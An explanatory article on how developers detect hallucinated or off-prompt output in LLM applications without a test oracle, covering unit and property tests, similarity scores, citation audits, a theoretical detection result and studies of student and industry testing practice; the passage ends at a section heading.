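# Hallucination in LLM-powered applications: how developers detect invented or irrelevant output without an automated oracle

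## Hallucinated output and the missing test oracle

An LLM-powered application is software in which a large language model (LLM) supplies a core function. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The application also includes prompts (the instructions it sends to the model), any documents it retrieves, ordinary code and an interface. Such applications sometimes return false statements, invented details or answers to questions nobody asked. Developers have trouble catching these faults automatically because an ordinary software test compares a program's output with a known correct result, and they have no such result for most generated text.

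Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, studied how student teams tested 21 applications built around language models. One feature the students chose was generating recipes from available ingredients. Suppose a user of such an application lists eggs, spinach, feta and rice, excludes nuts, and asks for a recipe. The application might return a dish that begins "Dice your leftover chicken", though the user never mentioned chicken. It might return a decent omelette recipe but add that cooked rice keeps safely on the kitchen counter for three days, which is false and could make someone ill. Or it might skip the recipe and return four paragraphs on where to buy good feta.

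The chicken is a fabrication, which a checker can detect by comparing the output with the user's list. The rice note is a factual error that can't be detected from the list, so whoever checks it has to know something about food safety or look it up. The shopping advice may be entirely accurate, but it is off-prompt output, meaning output that ignores the request or its constraints, whether or not it is true. Detecting it requires comparing the output with the request.

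Hallucination in the broad sense includes both fabrications and factual errors. It is output that presents something false or invented as fact, whether judged against the world, a supplied source or the user's own input. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the system card (the report on abilities and risks that accompanies a model) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, with separate sections for factual hallucinations and input hallucinations.

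The categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. A recipe with walnuts contains no false statement, but it is off-prompt because the user excluded them. A recipe that lists chicken without implying that the user has any could be classified either way. Nearly every recipe calls for salt and oil, and people generally accept this even though the user did not list them. Someone has to decide what the list meant before judging whether the output fits it.

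Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes how its meaning has broadened. Early work in language processing used it for text that departs from a supplied source. Later authors applied it to falsehoods about the world, and some to output that conflicts with instructions, which would include the shopping advice. Kim and colleagues want to limit the term to confident wrong answers, where "confident" means only that the response does not express uncertainty. Their definition would exclude "I'm not sure, but maybe three days." They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own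 work had done so.

There is a good argument for the narrow definition, since a hedged answer at least warns the reader to check. But its formal version starts from a question with a known right answer, so it suits trivia better than recipes. The broad definition is probably more useful to a developer, because the application should not print a falsehood about rice even if it is hedged.

### How a model produces text

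A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends.

After the words "fold in the", the model might give "spinach" a probability of 70%, "feta" 25% and "chicken" 5%. (These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probabilities over many thousands of tokens.) Sampling draws the next token at random in those proportions, so about one run in twenty draws "chicken". The rest of the recipe then builds on that choice, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. A developer who tries the request once will probably see nothing wrong, but over twenty tries the chance of drawing "chicken" at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about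 64%.

Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5, chicken drops from 5% to just under 0.5%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so chicken disappears. The false note about rice might remain. If it is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding will produce it on every run, and that consistency will make it look more trustworthy than it is.

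Much of the variation is only in the wording. When Kim and colleagues put questions to open-weight Llama models under several decoding settings, the responses matched word for word only 34% of the time, but the researchers' labels for whether and how the model went wrong on a question agreed 85% of the time. A tester therefore cannot conclude from two different texts that one is wrong, although the substance does sometimes change. Magalhaes and colleagues point out that an application's behaviour can also drift when a provider updates its model, even if nobody has changed the application's code.

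Nothing in the procedure separates true sentences from false ones, because the probabilities reflect how text tends to continue. True statements are often likely continuations, since much of the training text is accurate, but "keeps for three days" is as fluent as "keeps for one day in the fridge" and comes out in the same tone. A database query that finds no record usually returns an error or an empty result, whereas a model that lacks good information about rice can still return a sentence about it. Kim and colleagues exclude fluency from their definition because nearly every output of a current model is fluent, so fluency doesn't help distinguish hallucinations from other output.

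### How often current models hallucinate

Models can also express uncertainty, and recent ones often do so on hard questions. ECLeKTic, a Google dataset in 12 languages, tests models with questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly, the lowest share among the models compared, and expressed uncertainty on 55.2%.

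Whether 12.1% is the hallucination rate depends on the denominator. If all the remaining answers were right, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Wrong answers then make up 12% of all questions, 18% of the questions it failed to get right, and 27% of the questions to which it gave a definite answer. People publish all three figures as the hallucination rate. The last is closest to what a user experiences when the application gives a definite answer, and it is more than twice the first.

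*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for hallucination rates between 22% and 94% across 26 leading models. If a rate counts only the questions a model did not get right, a model with a 94% rate could still be right most of the time. The same paper reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell from 98.2% to 64.4% between evaluation conditions, so results also depend heavily on how a tester asks the question.

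On narrower tasks, the newest models can appear almost free of hallucinations. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted responses containing unsupported false information on a benchmark of conversations about stroke care. OpenAI's o3 produced nine in October 2025, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 produced none in June 2026. This is real progress, but a model with no errors on a finite test can still make them. For example, no errors in 100 independent answers is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate a busy recipe application would soon give a bad answer. New releases also don't always reduce the number of false answers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

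None of these benchmarks measures the recipe application. They work because somebody wrote the correct answers beforehand or paid experts to grade the responses.

### The test oracle

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output for a given input is correct. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. In a later text, Howden described an oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, which could take many forms, including tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of what the program should do. The tester Michael Bolton quotes that passage on his blog DevelopSense and disagrees with its emphasis on correctness. He argues that no oracle can prove a program correct, and that an oracle should be judged by whether it helps a tester recognise a problem.

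Barr and colleagues define an oracle more strictly, as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and what came back, and returns true or false. The function is partial, so for some records it returns no verdict. A looser version returns a probability between 0 and 1. To judge how good an oracle is, they compare it with a ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, though they concede that nobody can have one except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only records that the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts all such records.

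A check can easily lack either property. If the recipe application's check rejects only recipes with nuts, it is unsound because it accepts the unlisted chicken. A stricter check that rejects any ingredient missing from the user's list catches the chicken, but it is incomplete because it also rejects a valid omelette recipe that includes unlisted salt.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing when no practical and reliable oracle exists. Elaine Weyuker wrote about it in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. One kind, which Barr and colleagues quote, is a program written to find an answer that isn't already known. A simulation of next week's weather is an example.

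The weather simulation has one correct output, which nobody knows yet. The recipe application has thousands of acceptable outputs for a request such as eggs, spinach, feta and rice, and waiting will not settle which of them was right. Still, Weyuker also observed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton illustrates this with the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. Walnuts in a recipe for someone who excluded nuts are the same kind of mistake, and much of the testing of generated text consists of looking for others like it.

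### Specified, derived, implicit and human oracles

Barr and colleagues sort research on test oracles by what determines whether a program's output is correct. Of the 694 publications they collected from 1978 to 2012, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived ones and 76 with implicit ones. Only 56 dealt with how to cope when there is no automated oracle and a person has to judge the output. Most text written by a language model has to be judged this way.

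A specified oracle checks output against an explicit statement of what the program should do. For the recipe application, the developer might require a title, a list of ingredients with quantities and at least three numbered steps, and have a short program reject anything else. That would catch the four paragraphs on buying feta, unless the model put its shopping advice in the required format. It would not catch the problem with the rice, because the specification covers only form, and nobody has written a formal specification of true statements about food.

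Without a specification, testers can derive an oracle from other sources, such as the documentation, a second program that does the same job, or an earlier version of the software. A developer who moves the recipe application to a newer model could rerun last month's requests and compare the results with the saved recipes. If the old version left out nuts whenever a user excluded them, the new one should too. This comparison is reliable only where the old version was right. If both versions print the rice note, the comparison won't reveal the error. Testers can also check whether outputs change as they should when inputs change. For example, if the user removes feta from the list, the new recipe should not include it.

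Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the task, because some behaviour is wrong in almost any program. If a user submits an empty ingredient list and the recipe application crashes or hangs for two minutes, a tester can record a fault without knowing anything about cooking. Testers can apply these oracles to huge numbers of random inputs with little effort. However, they detect almost no hallucinations, because output like the chicken recipe arrives on time and displays properly.

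A person therefore has to read the recipe. A tester who cooks would notice rice that goes into the pan raw two minutes before serving, and a user who opens the fridge and finds no chicken is also an oracle. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information when automated oracles are unavailable, because people bring expectations and background knowledge that nobody wrote into a specification. But reading takes time, and sampling multiplies it. Fifty test requests with ten samples each, at two minutes a recipe, take nearly 17 hours to read, and a developer who then changes the prompt has to start again.

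Human verdicts can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, by Cem Kaner, treats every oracle as a heuristic, a useful aid that sometimes points to the wrong decision. A tester who believes the rice note, for example, will pass it. People make mistakes even when the material is precise. Barr and colleagues describe a study in which people had to identify the incorrect statements in a list that a tool had inferred about some Java programs, and they misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

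## Why automated tests rarely catch hallucinations

A developer facing 17 hours of recipe reading will want a program to do it instead. The usual tool is a unit test, a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with a stored one. For the recipe application, a conventional unit test in Python might look like this:

```python
def test_recipe():
    result = suggest_recipe(
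        have=["eggs", "spinach", "feta", "rice"],
        exclude=["nuts"],
    )
    assert result == (
        "Spinach and feta omelette. Beat three eggs, "
        "fold in the spinach and feta, and cook for "
        "four minutes. Serve with the rice."
    )
```

The assertion at the end passes only if the application returns the stored text character for character, so it will fail almost every time. "Whisk three eggs" fails, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a cook. A recipe for spinach fried rice also fails, though it is just as good an answer. Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs more alike, but Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues cite evidence in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that outputs can vary even then.

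It's also unclear where the stored text should come from. The developer probably ran the application once, liked the recipe and pasted it in. Any error in that output then becomes part of the expected result.

The right answer to the same request can change. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* that responses also depend on the earlier conversation, the state of the system and outside knowledge. If the user mentioned two messages ago that the eggs had gone off, suggesting an omelette is no longer a good answer to the same request.

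Unit tests are still useful in such an application, because most of its code is ordinary code. Ma and colleagues divide an application into an outer shell (interfaces, parsing, retries), a layer that assembles prompts, and the model itself. Ordinary tests work as usual in the shell, but are less useful in the prompt layer and least useful for the model. They can also prevent some output that looks like hallucination. If a bug drops the user's nut exclusion from the prompt, the model may well suggest walnuts. A unit test that builds the prompt and looks for "nuts" in it would find the bug without calling the model.

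### Word-overlap scores and model-written answers

An obvious fix is to replace the exact match with a similarity score. ROUGE, a widely used score, counts the words an output shares with a reference answer. One simple version divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts.

Suppose the reference is "Never keep cooked rice on the counter for three days." The false sentence "Keep cooked rice on the counter for three days" shares all nine of its words with the reference and scores 18/19, or about 0.95. "Put leftover rice in the fridge within an hour" is sound advice, but it shares only "rice" and "the" and scores 4/19, or about 0.21. A test with any pass mark between those scores accepts the dangerous sentence and rejects the safe one.

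In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgements. ROUGE had high recall but extremely low precision, so people disagreed with a large share of its positive verdicts. Researchers had been using ROUGE to grade hallucination detectors. When Janiak and colleagues regraded several established detectors with measures closer to human judgement, the detectors' performance dropped by up to 45.9%. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics on 37 language models and also found that the metrics often fail to match human judgement. Evaluation by a language model, GPT-4, did best overall, though model judges also make errors.

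Some newer scores compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. They handle paraphrase better, but as Ma and colleagues note, someone has to choose the threshold, and a sentence and its negation can easily both pass or both fail.

The developer could also ask a model to write the expected answer, but would then need a reason to trust that answer. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote test oracles or acted as them, mostly for ordinary software. For each oracle, they asked what could justify its verdict.

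The running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The year 1900 was not one, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. If a model is given the written rule, it can produce a test that expects "false" for 1900, and anyone who doubts the test can consult the rule. If the model relies on its training data instead, it might produce the same test, or one that expects "true" and fails a correct program. The developer has nothing to check either test against.

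In 17 of the 83 studies, the oracle relied mainly on the model's own knowledge. Hallucination was found in 44 studies, where models asserted behaviour that the program did not have, and 38 studies reported weak or missing assertions. Only 13 tested the oracle by planting faults in a program to see whether the oracle caught them. These counts of studies don't give an error rate, but they suggest that expectations written by a model need checking too.

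The problem is worse for the recipe application because the same model may write both the output and the expected answer. If the model tends to produce the three-day rice note, it will probably include the note in both, and the test will pass. Generating several expected answers and keeping what they agree on helps only partly. Mughal and Bilal consider agreement among versions from one model weaker evidence than an independently developed reference, because the versions can share a mistake.

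### Checks that need no expected answer

A developer gets further by dropping the expected recipe altogether and testing for properties that every acceptable recipe should have:

```python
def test_recipe_properties():
    r = suggest_recipe(
        have=["eggs", "spinach", "feta", "rice"],
        exclude=["nuts"],
    )
    text = str(r).lower().replace("minute", "")
    assert r["title"] and len(r["steps"]) >= 3
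    assert not any(w in text for w in ["nut", "almond", "pecan"])
    assert sum(s["minutes"] for s in r["steps"]) == r["total_minutes"]
```

These assertions work whichever dish comes back. The first is a simple schema check, which tests only the structure of the output.

The list of forbidden words is hard to get right. The test has to delete "minute" before searching, because that word contains "nut". The search still wrongly flags nutmeg and butternut squash, and the list misses marzipan, which contains almonds. The developer can keep adding words, and for a serious allergy probably should, but some brands of pesto contain cashews and others don't, so the word "pesto" alone doesn't show whether a recipe contains nuts.

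The arithmetic check catches a recipe labeled as taking 15 minutes when its steps add up to 25. But it also rejects a good recipe in which the rice simmers while the cook whisks the eggs, because it counts the overlapping minutes twice. Passing the check also doesn't show that the cooking times are right.

A program can also check whether a cited paper, link or imported software package exists by querying a bibliographic database, requesting the page or searching the package registry. A failed lookup is good evidence that the application invented the item, although databases have gaps and websites go down. A successful lookup shows only that something with that name or address exists. The application might support its rice note with a link to a real food safety page that gives the opposite advice.

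Some applications act as agents, where the model calls other software in a series of steps. The application's own log can serve as an oracle for these. If the recipe application reports that it has ordered feta, the log should contain a successful call to the shop's ordering function for feta. Dobslaw and colleagues give a similar example with a program that sorts bug reports. A separate function searches for earlier reports of the same bug, and any report number that the program gives as a duplicate must be one that the function returned. These comparisons are exact and take little effort, but they can't show whether the function found the right report or whether the user wanted feta.

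### An audit of 111 million references

Scientific references are close to the best case for this kind of lookup, because a cited paper either exists or does not, and large indexes list most real papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review).

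Their program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two bibliographic databases, matching 95.1% of the references. A small OpenAI model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, leaving 2.33% unmatched, and a second attempt at extracting the titles reduced that to 1.54%. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

Some references go unmatched because of a garbled title or an obscure journal, and this happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 too. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier unmatched rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to hallucination. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in social science, law and the humanities. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain an estimated 146,932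 hallucinated citations from 2025. This estimate covers the papers as a whole, and the method cannot be used to identify which unmatched references a model invented.

People did not reliably catch non-existent citations either. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got through moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the non-existent citations remained in the published journal versions.

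Counts of fabricated references vary enormously with the method, even though whether a paper exists is a definite fact. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University used AI to separate fabrications from formatting discrepancies in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. It found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. An excess over a baseline may include ordinary errors that became more common for other reasons, while a strict check of each reference probably misses inventions that it can't confirm.

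Both audits show fabricated references becoming more common, with the sharpest rise starting around mid-2024. In the Topaz audit, the share of papers citing a non-existent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*).

The lookup may become less reliable over time. Google Scholar creates entries for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for publications that don't exist. Their procedure accepted a title if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference would pass once enough authors had copied it.

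An existence check also doesn't test whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider real papers cited for claims they don't support more common than invented titles and harder to detect, with reliable methods still under development. They matched only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors or year could also pass.

### Single-output and aggregated oracles

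Dobslaw and colleagues call a check that judges a single output an atomic oracle. Every assertion above is one. An aggregated oracle applies an atomic oracle to several observations and combines the verdicts by a rule. The observations might be ten runs of the same request, or runs with paraphrased requests or different models. They can also be repeated verdicts on a single output, if the checker is a language model whose verdicts can vary.

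The pass rule should depend on how serious a failure would be. If a recipe includes an excluded allergen in even one run, the whole test should fail, but a friendly tone in eight runs out of ten may be enough. Developers can also report how the results vary instead of setting a pass mark, or give more weight to the judges that have proved more reliable.

To show how much a single run can mislead, Dobslaw and colleagues had DroidAgent, a program in which a language model operates Android apps, try ten times to create a flashcard deck named "Computer Science". It succeeded nine times with GPT-4o and once with the older GPT-3.5. A test with one run would therefore usually pass the GPT-4o version but sometimes fail it. Current models are far more capable, but any application that fails occasionally has the same problem. The result also depends on the atomic check. The paper's sample test requires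 the deck's name on the screen and fewer than 20 actions. The one successful GPT-3.5 run took exactly 20 actions, so it would have failed that test.

Ten runs also have about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of recipes. A developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is practical when the atomic check is a few lines of code. None of the six open-source testing frameworks that Dobslaw and colleagues examined had explicit rules for combining repeated runs of the same input, although a developer can write the loop by hand.

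Repeating a test helps catch intermittent faults, but not faults that its checks don't cover. If the application prints the rice note in all ten runs, and the atomic oracle checks only the format, the nuts and the minutes, all ten runs pass.

### The detection game

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) investigated whether any algorithm could detect hallucinations, even with unlimited computing power. They treated detection as a game between a detector and an adversary.

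The game starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate "languages", L1, L2, L3 and so on. Each language is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The adversary secretly picks one language, K, to be the real world. It also picks G, the set of everything the model might output. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

At each step the adversary reveals one true statement from K. It can choose the order and repeat statements, but it must eventually reveal every statement in K. The detector may ask a finite number of questions of the form "is this statement in G?" and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It gets no feedback. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct from some step onwards, and it doesn't have to announce when it has reached that step.

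Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with whole numbers in place of statements. Language L2 contains the multiples of 2, L3 the multiples of 3, and so on. Suppose the adversary picks L2 as the real world and reveals 10, 4, 2, 16 and further even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3, are odd.

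The detector can win this particular game by assuming that the smallest number so far identifies the language. Its assumption is L10 at first, then L4, and from the third number onwards L2, after which it only has to search G for an odd number. (The paper remarks in passing that no detector exists for this collection of languages. That appears to be a slip, because the collection meets the condition that the paper itself gives for when one exists.)

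### Detection is as hard as identification

In the number game, the detector first worked out which language it was dealing with. The paper's main theorem is that this step can't be avoided. A collection of languages allows hallucination detection in the limit if and only if it allows language identification in the limit. In the identification problem, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, a learner sees the same stream of true statements and must eventually settle on the correct language.

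The first direction of the proof assumes that an identification algorithm exists. The detector runs it on the revealed statements and treats its current answer as the real world. At each step, the detector checks one more statement from the list of all possible statements, and it guesses "hallucinates" if it finds one that is in G but not in that world. Once the identification algorithm has settled on K, the detector will find any false output after finitely many steps.

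Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify the language. The learner discards every candidate that lacks one of the revealed statements. This eventually removes every wrong candidate except those that contain all of K plus other statements, since no true statement can rule them out. The learner then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually flags the oversized candidates as hallucinating because they contain statements outside K. The learner picks the earliest candidate on the list that passes both tests, which is eventually the correct language.

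Identification is impossible for some very simple collections, so by the theorem detection is impossible for them too. Let statement n be "cooked rice is safe after n hours on the counter". In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In one further world, rice never spoils and all the statements are true. Suppose the model outputs every statement.

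An argument like Gold's shows that an adversary can defeat any detector here. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector guesses "hallucinates". A working detector must eventually guess this, because statement 1 fits world 1, where the model hallucinates. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector guesses "hallucinates" again, moves on to statement 3, and continues forever. Every statement eventually appears, so the real world is the one where rice never spoils and the model does not hallucinate. But the detector has guessed "hallucinates" infinitely often, so it never settles on the correct answer.

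In 1980 Dana Angluin showed which collections of languages avoid this problem. Each language must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its own statements that no smaller language within it contains in full. For the multiples of 2, the number 2 is a tell-tale. The world where rice never spoils has none, because any finite set of statements about safe rice also fits a world where rice spoils a little later.

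Detection becomes possible in a second version of the game, where the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. The adversary goes through all possible statements, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector checks whether G contains any statement labelled "false". If the model never hallucinates, the detector never finds one. If it does hallucinate, one of its false statements comes up after finitely many steps, and the detector is right from then on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection (one whose languages can be written as a list). In the rice example, the statement "safe after 12 hours", labelled false, would be enough for the detector to catch the hallucination.

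### What the theorem implies in practice

The detector in the theorem's game judges the model as a whole, and the correct verdict is "hallucinates" even if only one statement is false among infinitely many true ones. A developer can safely assume that verdict for any current model, but still needs to know whether a particular recipe contains a falsehood, or how many recipes in a thousand do. Karbasi and colleagues mention a version closer to the question of how many, in which the detector decides whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, but they leave it for future work.

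A guarantee in the limit is also both too strict and too lax to measure usefulness. It is too strict because a detector that keeps making one mistake in every thousand guesses fails the definition, even though developers would find it useful. It is too lax because a detector can be wrong for the first billion steps and still meet the definition if it is right afterwards. Related work does include rates. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that with randomly drawn true and false examples, a learner's probability of failing to identify the language can decrease exponentially as the number of examples grows. That is a much stronger guarantee than eventual success, but it does not give the number of labelled recipes a developer would need.

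The game has no prompts either. A true paragraph about buying feta counts as correct whatever the user asked for, so the theorem doesn't cover irrelevant output. Karbasi and colleagues expect they could extend the theorem to include prompts.

The positive result is also less reassuring than it sounds. Its detector only compares the model's possible outputs with a list of known falsehoods that will eventually include every falsehood, and doesn't generalise from examples. Whoever supplies the labels is the test oracle, so the theorem assumes the oracle problem is already solved. Karbasi and colleagues present the result as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, but that support is fairly loose because real training uses a limited number of labels and depends on generalising from them. The practical lesson is probably just that a developer who saves only good recipes should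 save the bad ones too, with a note of what was wrong.

Detectors trained on labelled examples can be useful even if they make many mistakes. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes one for LLaDA, a model that fills in its answer over 128 steps instead of writing from left to right. The detector caught 66%, 69% and 88% of wrong answers on three sets of factual questions, with a false alarm rate of at most 30%. It typically raised the alarm well before the answer was complete, at steps 28, 24 and 8 respectively.

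If a detector did as well on recipes as on the hardest of those sets, and 10 recipes in 100 contained a falsehood, it would flag about 7 of the 10 and raise up to 27 false alarms. A person would then read up to 34 recipes instead of 100 and miss about 3 bad ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, recommends using labelled examples from the particular deployment to choose the alarm threshold, weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from misses. In a recipe application, a developer might tolerate many false alarms about advice on storing rice, but very few about whether the user owns salt.

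## How development teams test in practice

When a detector flags 34 recipes out of 100, a person still has to read those 34. The student teams that Magalhaes and colleagues studied tested mostly by hand from the start, and later studies found that professional teams also rely heavily on people to read output.

### Testing in student projects

The 21 teams, with four to six members each, were taking a third-year university course in software development and architecture. Each team had to deploy an application with a database and a language model in a core role. The course taught several testing techniques, and testing counted towards the grade. At the end, each student wrote a report on how the team had tested, and the researchers analysed all 99 reports. They describe five approaches, from most to least common:

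1. Exploratory testing by hand. The tester tries an input, looks at the result and then chooses the next input, within a stated goal such as probing unusual requests.
2. Ad hoc testing by hand. The tester improvises with no goal or plan and usually keeps no notes, often just after a change to the code.
3. Scripted testing by hand. The tester works through test cases that the team wrote beforehand.
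4. Automated unit tests, mostly of backend functions and the code that reads the model's responses.
5. Automated integration tests, which check that data passes correctly between the model, the database and the interface.

Most teams combined several of these methods. The paper ranks them without giving counts, so exploratory testing may have led by a wide or narrow margin. The top two are also hard to tell apart. One student, quoted as an example of exploratory testing, wrote that the team "mainly tried different prompts and analyzed the results". That description includes no goal or plan and could equally apply to ad hoc testing. Students whose grade depended on testing also had a reason to make it sound organised.

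Scripted tests fixed the inputs, but a person still had to judge the outputs. One student described writing the test cases first and then checking by hand whether the outputs followed the prompt.

Magalhaes and colleagues divide the faults teams found into code faults and model-behaviour faults. Code faults included errors in backend logic, incorrectly passed parameters and misunderstandings between teammates about how to build a prompt. Model-behaviour faults included irrelevant or inconsistent responses, and outputs that changed drastically after a small rewording of the prompt. One student reported that the model invented ingredients that were not in the user's picture and suggested recipes that did not stick to the ingredients provided.

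Teams often checked their own code first, even when the model seemed to be at fault. This is sensible, but code faults and model faults can be hard to tell apart afterwards. As an example of an interface error, the paper quotes a student whose application had trouble with the purchase links and prices it gave for computer parts. It is unclear from the quotation whether the code put a correct price in the wrong field or the model made the price up, which would be a hallucination rather than a code fault.

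Teams often encountered hallucinations they could not trace to any code. To detect and manage them, they relied on manual exploratory testing, user reviews and prompt refinement (changing the model's instructions and testing again). Automated methods were rarely applicable, according to the paper, but one student reported integration tests that checked whether the output fitted the current inventory and the user's dietary restrictions. Such tests could catch ingredients that were unavailable or that the user couldn't eat, so "rarely applicable" probably partly reflects what students had time to try in one course.

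The evidence consists of the students' own statements. The researchers had ChatGPT extract and label passages in which a student made an explicit claim, and then two researchers checked every labelled passage. This would catch a wrong label but not a relevant passage that ChatGPT had skipped. The 99 reports are not independent observations, because teammates were describing the same project, so twelve reports of a technique could come from only two teams. Since nobody planted known faults in the applications, the study can't show what share of hallucinations any of the five approaches caught.

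### Testing in product teams

Professional developers with far more resources reported similar problems. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 managers, engineers and data scientists at Microsoft whose products included language models. They also emailed a survey to 12,878 people who had contributed to code repositories containing LLM code. Fewer than 3% responded (332 people), and 182 of the responses concerned work on LLM features. People struggling with testing may have been more likely to answer, or less likely because they were busy. The study also covers only one company, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

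Manual effort was the most common of the challenges the survey covered, at 76.6% of respondents. One interviewee said nobody could fully automate the process "because it requires us to keep our brain on".

Many teams had automated some of their testing. About 61% of respondents had adopted conventional software tests beyond unit tests, such as reliability tests. A language model judged subjective qualities of the output for 50.6% of respondents, and 43.3% had written tests that accept a range of answers instead of a single one. Fewer had automated end-to-end tests (38.2%) or run evaluations on a schedule (29.6%).

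Hardly anyone who had tried these practices called them useless, but this is weak evidence that they work. Nahar and colleagues counted people as satisfied even if they had found a practice only "somewhat useful", and they did not test the practices themselves. Only 3.3% of respondents had tried using language models as judges and found them not useful, yet 65.6% reported that such evaluations were unreliable and often needed several attempts. An unreliable judge could still be useful because some teams used a model for a first pass and had people review the results.

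Some of the difficulty came from habits from testing ordinary software. One interviewee described engineers who treated a benchmark like unit tests and wanted every case to pass, even though 63 failures simply showed the system's limits.

Manual review also became harder once a product was in use, because privacy rules prevented developers from reading customers' conversations to check for invented content. All the interviewed teams released new features to a small group first, often inside the company, and some worked with customers who had agreed to try features early and report problems. About a quarter of survey respondents had used a language model to assess live behaviour without revealing the private text to a developer.

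Microsoft has dedicated tools and staff for this work, which most companies lack. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) therefore interviewed 19 practitioners from a wider range of organisations, from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, between February and May 2025. The practitioners included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, and most worked on products built on other companies' models.

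Seventeen participants described collecting user feedback, 15 described evaluation by experts, 13 automated tests, and 12 informal checks. These counts don't measure how much participants relied on each activity. Informal checks were mentioned least, but one participant called them "irreplaceable" and another considered a designer's own impressions the most important evaluation.

The figure for automated tests uses a broad definition that includes looking up public leaderboards to choose a model and computing word-overlap scores such as ROUGE. One participant found standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. Only three participants were using models to judge output, and another had rejected the method because nobody could trace how a model reached its judgments.

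An informal check, or "vibe check", usually means trying the application and forming an impression. Only three participants could clearly explain what they did beyond that. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the results aloud and scored each out of ten in a large spreadsheet. She still described the outcome as based on vibes. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement first prompted informally to find out what to look for. He then generated more samples with different models and settings, and had users rate them.

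These accounts rely on memory, because the researchers did not watch anyone test. Practitioners who agree to an hour-long interview about evaluation may also care about it more than most practitioners do.

Van der Maden and colleagues misstate two figures from the Microsoft survey. They write that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but the number is a share of respondents. They also write that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms, but Nahar and colleagues report that figure for the problem of lacking such mechanisms or using them inconsistently.

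### What counts as a bug

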